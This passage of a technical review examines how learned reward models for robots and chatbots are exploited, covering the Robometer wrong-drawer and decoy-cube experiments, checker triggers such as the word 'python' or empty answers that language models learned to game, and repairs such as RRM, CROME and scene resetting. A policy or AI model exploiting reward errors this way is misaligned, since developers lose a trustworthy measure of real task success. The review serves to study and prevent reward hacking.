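The number of training steps was always three times the number of examples, so larger sets also meant longer training, and the two effects can't be separated. Longer training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because training on twenty human videos per task took just as many steps and did no comparable harm.

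The test may also understate the value of the policy's own failures. All 250 attempts came from two other policies, whereas the researchers trained π0 in the robot trials. A reward model specialised in π0's mistakes might score worse on this test but still be more useful for training π0. The researchers used the test to decide how many examples to use from each source in the robot trials, so nobody knows how a policy trained with the twenty-attempt model would have performed. Their offline scores were also only a weak guide to policy success, as the previous section noted.

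With five simulated examples per task, plain, untextured scenes worked as well as detailed reconstructions. With ten, detailed scenes improved the model further, but plain ones made it worse than the original. The two kinds of scene ran in different simulators, so the graphics may not be the only cause of the difference.

GPT-4o, a general model, did not improve when given five failures in its prompt, whichever of the four sources they came from. Tian and colleagues found that a similar procedure helped GPT-5, so the newer model may make better use of examples.

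The program simulates failures by making the robot stop early, leave its gripper open, knock the object, drop it too soon or miss the target. It never makes the robot pick the wrong object, so the simulated failures don't cover the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend this kind of negative example, and a simulator could easily produce it by replaying the same motion on a neighbouring drawer.

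### Near misses staged by hand

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) did stage this kind of failure in *PAKT*. Their robot learned four precise assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot on a computer's circuit board. For each task, they trained a classifier to recognise success from the robot's wrist cameras. An operator steered the robot around and held down a button whenever the task was complete. Images recorded while the button was down became positive examples, and all others became negative examples.

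The operator deliberately included near misses, such as a module only partly inserted, sitting at an angle, or touching the wrong slot, which is much like opening the wrong drawer. Each classifier trained on about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives. At ten images a second, the rate at which the robot receives commands, recording them would take less than eight minutes, not counting the time to reset the parts.

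The policy earned a reward when the classifier's probability exceeded 0.85, and the finished policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials. Johannsmeier and Narang report that the near misses reduced false positive rewards, but they give no comparison with a classifier trained without near misses. The policies also learned from demonstrations and frequent human corrections, which would have kept them away from many behaviours that might fool the classifier.

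Labelling with the button is quick but imperfect. Pressing it a moment late turns images of a completed task into false negatives, and releasing it late turns images of an unfinished task into false positives, the more dangerous error for a reward model.

The classifier also stays fixed while the policy trains, so it can't learn from a near miss that the operator didn't anticipate. Staging works best for tasks that can go wrong in only a few ways, such as fitting a part into a single slot. Retraining once on observed exploits may not be enough for a more open-ended task. In work on language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that policies still exploited a reward model, mostly in new ways, after it was retrained on about 15,000 pairs built from earlier exploits.

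### Cost and reliability compared with false descriptions

The table compares the main ways of producing a negative for a robot's reward model.

| Negative | Cost of one more | What establishes that it is false | Most likely labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's attempt, unchecked | Almost nothing during training | Nothing | The attempt succeeded |
| Policy's attempt, judged | A person's time, plus robot time if not already training | A person's judgement | The attempt was borderline |
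| Staged failure | Robot and operator time | The operator's intention | Success and failure images get mixed up |
| Simulated failure | Almost nothing once the scene exists | The simulator's state | The simulator differs from the real scene |
| Random instruction | Almost nothing | Low odds of a match | The instruction happens to be true |
| Generated near miss | A few calls to a language model | A checking model | The sentence is a true paraphrase |

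Description negatives are far easier to produce than failed behaviour, since one video can provide any number of them. They are not necessarily harder to label, because either way someone has to decide whether a sentence is true of a video. The more important difference between sources of negatives is how likely the sentence is to be true. A generator's high-scoring sentences are more often true as the reward model improves, and the policy's attempts more often succeed as the policy improves. A staged failure avoids both problems because the operator knows in advance that it will fail.

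Simulated failures give the most benefit for the effort when a simulator can represent the mistake. The simulator records which drawer moved, so it can label an attempt without relying on a vision model that may miss the same errors as the reward model. It could check generated descriptions in the same way, at least those about the positions of objects.

For the wrong drawer, a developer can use both kinds. Staging one video of the upper drawer opening and another of the middle drawer opening lets a contrastive loss compare videos as well as sentences, as GRIF's same-scene recordings do. A generator could then write more false descriptions for both videos with little extra work. Most of the effort goes into recording the wrong-drawer attempt, but a policy that has begun to exploit its reward will produce such attempts without staging.

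## Policies optimised against reward models that pass offline tests

Robometer, the reward model in the wrong-drawer example, had already done well on recorded attempts. To train it, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) collected more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt makes, so they also trained the model to predict which of two videos carries out an instruction better. For a single video, it predicts the progress at each frame and the probability of success.

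Robometer ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in recordings from scenes it had not been trained on. Its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.64 with the true order (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding the comparisons to its training raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

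Robometer also worked as a reward on a real robot, raising a policy's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%. The smaller RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving top scores to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, though Robometer makes the same kind of mistake with the drawers.

### The drawer experiment

Luo and colleagues built a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer doesn't open that far and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. The simulator's record of the drawers determines the outcome, while the reward models receive only camera images.

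The policy first learned from demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, it received Robometer's estimated probability of success as its reward. In the control runs, the reward was instead the true completion, which is the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm. The control runs are needed because a policy that gets better at pulling handles might open more wrong drawers under any reward.

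Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

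The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either side, so the differences in wrong-drawer failures are much too large to be noise. Every Robometer run raised these failures by at least 9 points, and no completion run raised them by more than about 4. Three further runs with each reward showed the same pattern. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that the reward was working.

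The published recipe rewards the policy for progress at each step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer recordings, the probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from another starting policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Robometer again raised both success, by 8.4 points, and wrong-drawer failures, by 3.8. They tested each policy from the same 512 starting conditions, so they could compare individual attempts before and after training. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training had therefore replaced weak attempts with decisive ones at either drawer, rather than switching the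 policy from the right drawer to the wrong one.

Training with Robometer also made policies open the wrong drawer more often on a physical robot. The researchers built a full-size copy of the cabinet and ran the policies on it without further training, with 120 trials for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. Both kinds of training also raised the success rate, which started at 10.8% and reached 17.5% with Robometer's reward and 20.0% with true completion.

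All the training took place in simulation, so these trials test the policies, not the reward. But the researchers also had Robometer score the videos of the starting policy on the real robot. Its average score was 0.59 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. With only 10 wrong-drawer failures and 13 successes, it is uncertain which of the two Robometer tends to score higher, but both averages are far above the average for all trials.

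### How a good overall score hid the error

A common test of a reward model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures, it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

Both numbers can be right because the overall figure is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that open the wrong drawer, then

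$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

The starting policy failed 424 times and opened the wrong drawer in 72 of those failures, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. The other failures mostly left the drawers alone and were easy for Robometer to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, $0.17\times0.539+0.83\times0.914=0.850$. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

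Something similar happened with the other starting policy. Across its attempts before and during training, a success outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 37% of the time, yet the overall AUROC was 0.813. This may partly explain why offline accuracy predicted policy success so poorly in the robot studies described earlier.

### Which outcomes grow

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new policy's distribution of attempts differs from the old one. Training then maximises

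$$\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}[r(b)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(b)$ is the reward for attempt $b$, and a smaller $\beta$ allows stronger optimisation. Define a reweighted policy $\pi^*(b)=\pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}/Z$, with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it in, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In other words, ideal training keeps the starting policy's attempts and makes each one more or less common according to its reward.

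Now group the attempts by outcome and write $\eta=1/\beta$ for the strength of optimisation. If outcome $c$ starts with share $p_0(c)$, its new share is

$$p_\eta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\eta r}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\eta r}]}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating at $\eta=0$ gives

$$\left.\frac{d\log p_\eta(c)}{d\eta}\right|_{\eta=0}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]$$

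So at first an outcome grows if its average reward is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to outscore success.

The table applies this to the drawer task. Luo and colleagues report average scores for successes, wrong-drawer failures and all attempts (0.32), which together determine the average for other failures. The values in the last column use $\eta=2$ and replace each attempt's score with the average for its outcome.

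| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | Gap from 0.32 | Share at $\eta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 47.4% |

The real policies ended at about 27% success and 25% wrong-drawer failures, close to what this crude calculation predicted. The researchers also made a more careful prediction by reweighting each attempt by its own score until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 percentage points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. Over all eight Robometer runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The predictions may have been too low because real training also produces behaviour that the starting policy never showed, which reweighting can't represent.

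The formula implies a demanding target for any retraining of the reward model. Suppose adversarial descriptions lowered the score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.45. The model would rank them well below successes and look much better in an offline test. But the average over all attempts would be about 0.30, so wrong-drawer failures would still become more common until training had raised the average reward to about 0.45. To prevent this increase, retraining would have to bring their score below about 0.30.

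Under strong optimisation, average scores matter less than which attempts score highest. Luo and colleagues saw this in experiments where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy, and so could settle on whichever input scored best. Over five drawer runs with Robometer as the reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 18% to 83% of attempts, and success fell from 19% to 7%. A developer would notice such a fall in success, so the milder case is in some ways more dangerous.

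### Predictions made before training

The researchers tested the formula in advance on another simulated task, in which the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits next to the red cube. Half of the demonstrations used to train the starting policy showed the decoy being stacked, and the policy mostly chose a cube by its position. Stacking the decoy was therefore an alternative to stacking the target rather than to a feeble attempt, so the researchers compared the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

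When the decoy was near-red, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whether the cube there was the red one or the decoy. When the decoy was blue, which cube was stacked mattered more than its position. The table shows average scores from before training for the three arrangements tested.

| Arrangement | Decoy stacked | Target stacked | All attempts | Predicted to grow? | Decoy stacks, before → after |
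|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Target in the favoured position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Decoy in the favoured position, sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated the decoy stacks, so the reward caused the rise to 69%. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training raised success to 88% and 84%. Swapping the two cubes was enough to make the same reward model a good reward instead of a harmful one.

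Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer records attempts by the starting policy, labels their outcomes, scores every attempt with the reward model, and flags a problem if the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, at most a tenth of the number in one training run. It was correct in all nine of their main studies, although in two of these they applied it after training.

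The difficult part is deciding what to compare a failure's score with. In all three stacking arrangements, the decoy stacks outscored the average attempt, so the comparison that worked for drawers would have flagged all three, two of them wrongly. The researchers chose the right comparison because they had studied how the policy picks a cube. A developer who doesn't know this could make both comparisons and treat either flag as a warning, but would get some false alarms.

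The cheaper experiments also tested LIV, a reward closer to this report's subject, which, like CLIP, scores an image by its cosine similarity to a sentence. In four stacking runs with LIV as the reward, decoy stacks rose from 28% to 69% of attempts in tests with the blue decoy, while correct stacks fell from 32% to 6%. Policies trained on true success learned the task, but their LIV scores fell. LIV caused no clear rise in wrong-object failures when the decoy was near-red, or in six drawer runs. Contrastive rewards are evidently open to this kind of exploitation, but its severity depends on the scene.

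### When a policy finds an error

Not every error in a reward leads to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of language models and the automatic checkers that supply their rewards, such as answer keys, unit tests and other models. They separate random errors, which strike regardless of what the response says, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A policy can't learn to cause a random error. In one study, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 76% when none were. (A model from another family collapsed at 30%.)

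Systematic errors can be far worse. Egashira and co-workers planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage followed the product of the extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it at the start.

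The KL formula contains the same kind of product. The initial growth in an outcome's share (not in the logarithm of its share) is its starting share times the gap between its score and the average score. For the wrong drawer this is $0.141\times0.29=0.041$, not far below the 0.055 for success. The wrong drawer was easy to exploit because the starting policy already opened it in about one attempt in seven.

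Errors that the starting policy rarely triggers are harder to predict. If an exploit occurs in one attempt out of 1,000, a check on 512 attempts has about a 60% chance of missing it. Whether training finds it is partly luck. In one of the reviewed studies, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. One clean training run is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

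The checker's error rate can also change as the policy improves. One checker that worked without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A developer would benefit from periodically repeating the pre-training check on the current policy, which could be done in step 1 of the proposed loop. Most of this evidence comes from language models doing mathematics, so the numbers may not apply to robots.

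### Naming a different drawer

To find out whether Robometer uses the name of the drawer at all, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts under other instructions. These are the average scores:

| Instruction given to Robometer | Video of a success (middle drawer) | Video of a wrong-drawer failure (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
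| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction specified the top drawer, its scores rose for videos of the middle drawer and fell slightly for videos of the top drawer, the opposite of what should happen.

With these scores, subtracting the score for a competing goal at scoring time makes the reward worse. The score for "open the middle drawer" minus the score for "open the top drawer" averages −0.068 for successes and +0.017 for wrong-drawer failures. With this difference as the reward, a success outscores a wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time, compared with 58% for the plain score. This happens because the model's score changes only slightly with the drawer's name, and in the wrong direction.

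Videos of the middle drawer score higher under all three drawer instructions, as they would if the video itself earned a bonus regardless of the instruction. But a video counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens only 20 mm further, so some of those videos may show a less complete opening, which could explain part of the gap without such a bonus.

RoboReward 8B made the same mistake, even though its training included instructions rewritten so that they didn't match the videos. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average score of 4.91 out of 5 to videos of the middle drawer opening and 4.83 to videos of the top drawer opening.

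Both models may have seen few examples of this kind. The prompts used to produce Lee and colleagues' rewritten instructions may have filtered out cases where the robot performs the right action on a neighbouring object. Liang and colleagues take two recordings with different instructions, pick one of the instructions, and train Robometer to prefer the matching video and to predict zero progress for the other. The two recordings don't have to share a scene or an action, so most pairs are probably easy to tell apart. Neither paper reports how many negatives involve the same action on a different object, so it is unclear whether the models lacked such examples or failed to learn from them.

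Luo and colleagues recommend such negatives but did not retrain either model to see if they help. The closest they came was training a small classifier to predict success from the policy's camera features. They used 384 labelled attempts, three quarters of which came from policies in earlier training experiments, including some policies trained on learned rewards. The classifier scored wrong-drawer failures at 0.05, below its average of 0.12. Six runs with it as the only reward raised success by 15.8 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 1.2. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did no better.

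This is good evidence that labelled failures from trained policies can repair the reward for one task. However, the classifier does not take an instruction as input, so the result is not evidence about whether such failures would train a general reward model to interpret "middle" correctly.

### Putting the other objects back

The researchers found a repair that requires no labels and no changes to Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they restore the simulator to the moment of each of the eight frames, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot pulled the upper drawer when the instruction didn't name it, the new video shows the arm moving while the drawer stays where it was.

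On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and left the average score of successes almost unchanged at 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.27, so the check predicted that wrong-drawer failures would not increase. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised decoy stacks to 69%, the repaired reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate after ordinary Robometer training.

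Two control experiments show that the reset itself made the difference. When the researchers redrew the frames without moving anything back, wrong-drawer failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512. When they instead gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, success fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all of the starting policy's successes nudged another drawer slightly, so they also earned no reward under that rule.

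The repair needs a simulator that can restore past states, so it can't provide rewards for a robot that trains in the real world. A developer with such a simulator could often compute true completion directly, which worked equally well. But redrawing the frames requires only a list of the objects the instruction names, not a definition of success for each task.

Resetting the scene also hides real damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the glass is upright again in the frames that Robometer scores. The method does not prevent exploits that involve only the robot or the named object, such as a gripper blocking the camera's view.

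## Language reward models trained on swapped prompts and edited answers

Robometer gave an open drawer about the same score whichever drawer the instruction named. A chatbot's reward model can make a similar mistake by giving an answer a high score regardless of the question. Researchers have tested several remedies.

These reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then trains on the reward model's scores. The prompt corresponds to the goal description and the answer to the behaviour, so pairing an answer with a different prompt makes a false pair, like pairing the upper-drawer video with "open the middle drawer".

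### The preference loss

The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the model's probability that the preferred answer $y^+$ beats the rejected answer $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the primary colours in a subtractive colour model. If the right answer (cyan, magenta and yellow) scores 2 and a wrong one (red, green and blue) scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The loss would be 1.31 if the scores were reversed.

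This is InfoNCE with one match and one negative, except that the candidates are answers to one prompt instead of descriptions of one behaviour, so a different term cancels. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding any function of the prompt alone to the score leaves the loss unchanged. For example, both colour answers could score 5 points more. This does no harm to a policy, which chooses its answer but not its prompt, but it matters to a developer who pools answers to many prompts and keeps the best. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating, the top 30% of answers had ratings about 0.1 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

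A bonus that depends on the answer doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, so training on preference pairs can either correct it or introduce it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by picking the longer answer. Both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so the model can do this without using the prompt.

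### Scoring an answer under the wrong prompt

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs of similar prompts with different right answers, such as questions about subtractive and additive primary colours. A reward model should score the answer "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher under the subtractive question. Models based on LLaMA-7B did so 49.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When they compared the two answers under a single prompt, they were right 53.6% of the time. People scored 81.7% on the first test and 82.8% on the second. Two remedies, swapping in synonyms during training and averaging each score with those of similar training examples, raised the models' scores on the two tests only to 54.1% and 57.3%.

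The 49.4% may exaggerate the problem. That test compares scores across prompts, but the preference loss doesn't constrain the part of a score that depends only on the prompt. A model in which this part is large and arbitrary would score about 50% even if it understood every question. This can't explain the 53.6%, because that part cancels when the prompt is fixed. Some test items are also doubtful. In one pair from Twitter, both messages say that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked, so either answer suits either prompt.

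Recent reward models do well on an easier version of the test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each answer under its own prompt and four random ones. For five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answer's own prompt scored highest 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers replaced every answer with the same canned reply, the original prompt scored highest only about 20% of the time, so differences between the prompts alone don't explain the result. They also had a language model write related prompts that asked for something else. For four of the five models, these prompts lowered the score by roughly 30% to 50% less than random prompts did, so near misses are also harder to detect in this test.

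### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), adds training pairs that include answers written for other prompts. For each preference pair, it draws two other examples at random, which gives two answers to the current prompt and four to other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight pairs, only one answer was written for the current prompt, and it is labeled the better one. In the remaining six, both answers were written for other prompts, and the pair is labeled a tie.

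The borrowed answers include preferred answers to other prompts, which keep their length, headings and bold type. These features therefore also appear in losing and tied answers, so they are much less useful for predicting the winner. Although a borrowed answer was written for another prompt, it is a behaviour negative because RRM's loss compares it with a proper answer to the same prompt, and never compares two prompts for the same answer.

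Most answers borrowed from other prompts are easy to reject, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept the pairs where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This resembles the filter in step 2 of the proposed loop, but they applied it only once. It probably also raises the share of mislabelled pairs, because a refusal or a general reply can suit many prompts. If such an answer scores well with a prompt it wasn't written for, the filter will keep it as a negative.

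On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose by 14 points, but accuracy on reasoning fell by 4. Liu and colleagues suspect that superficial features matter less in mathematics and code.

They also used each reward model to train a policy. The reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, and the policy learned from these choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, the win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. The average answer also shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Much of the gain seems to come from correcting the preference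 for length, since ODIN, an earlier method aimed only at length, reached 48.3%. The ties contributed little, since without them the win rate was 51.7% and the score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, was slightly higher.

In a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred training answers. The ordinary reward model then favoured answers that began this way, but RRM did so less.

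### Editing one attribute at a time

An off-topic answer teaches a reward model little about what separates two answers that are both on topic. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generate closer comparisons. Their method, CROME, works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model from Google, lists five attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
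2. It makes the preferred answer worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The original wins this comparison.
3. It improves the rejected answer on one attribute. The edited version wins.
4. Two answers to the same question, edited or not, go under an unrelated question and get a tie label.
5. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and those it already judges correctly and confidently drop out.

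In one of their examples, the accuracy edit to an answer about the causes of global warming replaced the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter. The robot equivalent would be two videos that differ only in which drawer opens.

Other edits change more than the quality they target. The clarity edit to the same answer deleted the explanations of how each cause leads to warming, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to reward length instead of clarity, and the ties are meant to prevent this. If the prompt asks for a cake recipe, for example, both versions of the warming answer are useless, so no difference between them should affect the score.

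With $\Delta$ as the difference between two answers' scores, the full loss is

$$L=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Srivastava and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. (They print the tie term with the opposite sign, which would drive tied answers apart and is presumably a slip.)

### How ties limit sensitivity

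Training on a preference pair always pushes the two scores further apart. The strength of the push is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and it shrinks as $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. A model trained only on negatives therefore never learns that some differences don't matter, which helps explain why some caption models rejected true paraphrases. Training on a tie pulls the scores back together, with strength $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$ when $\Delta$ is positive. If bullet points earn an answer one extra point under an unrelated question, the tie loss is 0.81, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the model stops giving that point.

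Ties therefore penalise the bonus $c(b)$ that description negatives leave in place. To train a robot's reward model, a developer could pair both the upper-drawer and middle-drawer videos with the description "wipe the table" and label them a tie. If a clear view of the gripper raised one video's score above the other's, the loss would increase. The developer would need a description that is false of both videos, but would not need to stage any failures.

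The protection is incomplete because a reward model can satisfy these ties by withholding the bonus only from off-topic answers. Srivastava and colleagues themselves say the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. But a policy's answers are mostly on topic, so the bonus could survive where the policy would exploit it.

CROME has another safeguard that many caption methods lack. Before filtering, edited answers are preferred about as often as they are rejected, so signs of editing don't reveal the label.

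In the ablations, training on edited answers without ties did worse than every version with ties. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. Another kind of tie did best on reWordBench, which rewords or reformats RewardBench's prompts and answers while mostly preserving their meaning. To create these ties, a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but keep its own style, and the rewritten answer is tied with the preferred one under the original question. These pairs are much like hard positives for captions.

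### CROME's accuracy

Srivastava and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. The pairwise kind reads both answers together and picks one. The Bradley-Terry kind scores each answer alone, as most reinforcement learning requires. These are accuracies in percent for models built on Google's Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | RewardBench, pairwise | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry | reWordBench, pairwise | reWordBench, Bradley-Terry |
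|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 81.2 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 83.5 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| CROME | 87.8 | 85.5 | 72.7 | 69.8 |

On RewardBench, CROME beats RRM by 5.3 points with the pairwise model but by only 2.0 with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the relevant one for a robot's reward. The Bradley-Terry model gained 11 points on safety questions and lost 3 on difficult chat questions. On held-out pairs from the original preference data, all the models scored between 74% and 75.2%, so the added data helped only on unfamiliar tests. The reWordBench figures come from the researchers' reconstruction of the benchmark, because the original data was not public.

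The quality of the edits matters a good deal. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them, the pairwise model's gain over RRM fell to 2.6 points on RewardBench, and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge. That seems fair, but at least half of the original gain was lost without the stronger editor.

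They also prove that, in an idealised setting, training on edited answers recovers the true weights of the quality attributes with an error that grows very slowly with the number of superficial features. The proof assumes that an edit leaves every superficial feature unchanged, but they justify using ties by arguing that edits often change such features. The theorem therefore offers limited support for the method in practice.

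### Picking the best of several answers

Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N selection instead of training a policy. In this method, a fixed language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. With GPT-4 as the judge, CROME's pick beat RRM's in 28% of cases and lost in 14% when $N$ was 4. When $N$ was 32, it won 45% and lost 22%. The rest were ties. The larger $N$ produced fewer ties, but CROME won about two thirds of the remaining comparisons at both sizes.

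On harmful prompts, picking from more answers made the results less safe with every reward model. The share of successful attacks rose from 32.5% at $N=2$ to 41.7% at $N=32$ with RRM, and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME, an increase about a fifth smaller.

Best-of-32 is also a weak test for rare exploits, since an exploit that occurs in one of every 1,000 answers would appear in only about 3% of sets.

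Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead train a decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from the answer. They include its error in the preference loss, so that answers that fit their prompt poorly get lower rewards. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, and best-of-N selection also improved. But an answer can fit its prompt without answering it well. The decoder's error was lower for an original answer than for a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but lower for a preferred answer than for a rejected one only about half the time. A safe refusal can also look off-topic, so Lu and colleagues leave the error out of the loss when the preferred answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one.

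### Contrasting states within answers

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, trained a language reward model contrastively, adapting Eysenbach and colleagues' method of matching actions with later states. Here a state $h$ is the model's internal embedding at one word or word fragment of an answer. Two states from the preferred answer, the second later than the first, form a match. A state from the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer form a negative. With $f$ as cosine similarity, the contrastive loss is

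$$L_C=-\log\sigma\big(f(h_i^+,h_j^+)\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(f(h_m^+,h_n^-))\big),\qquad i<j$$

and the total is the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\lambda L_C$. The goal in this method is a later state of a good answer, and the prompt never changes, so there are no description negatives. The negatives are random positions in rejected answers that the dataset already contains. Nobody generated them to fool the model.

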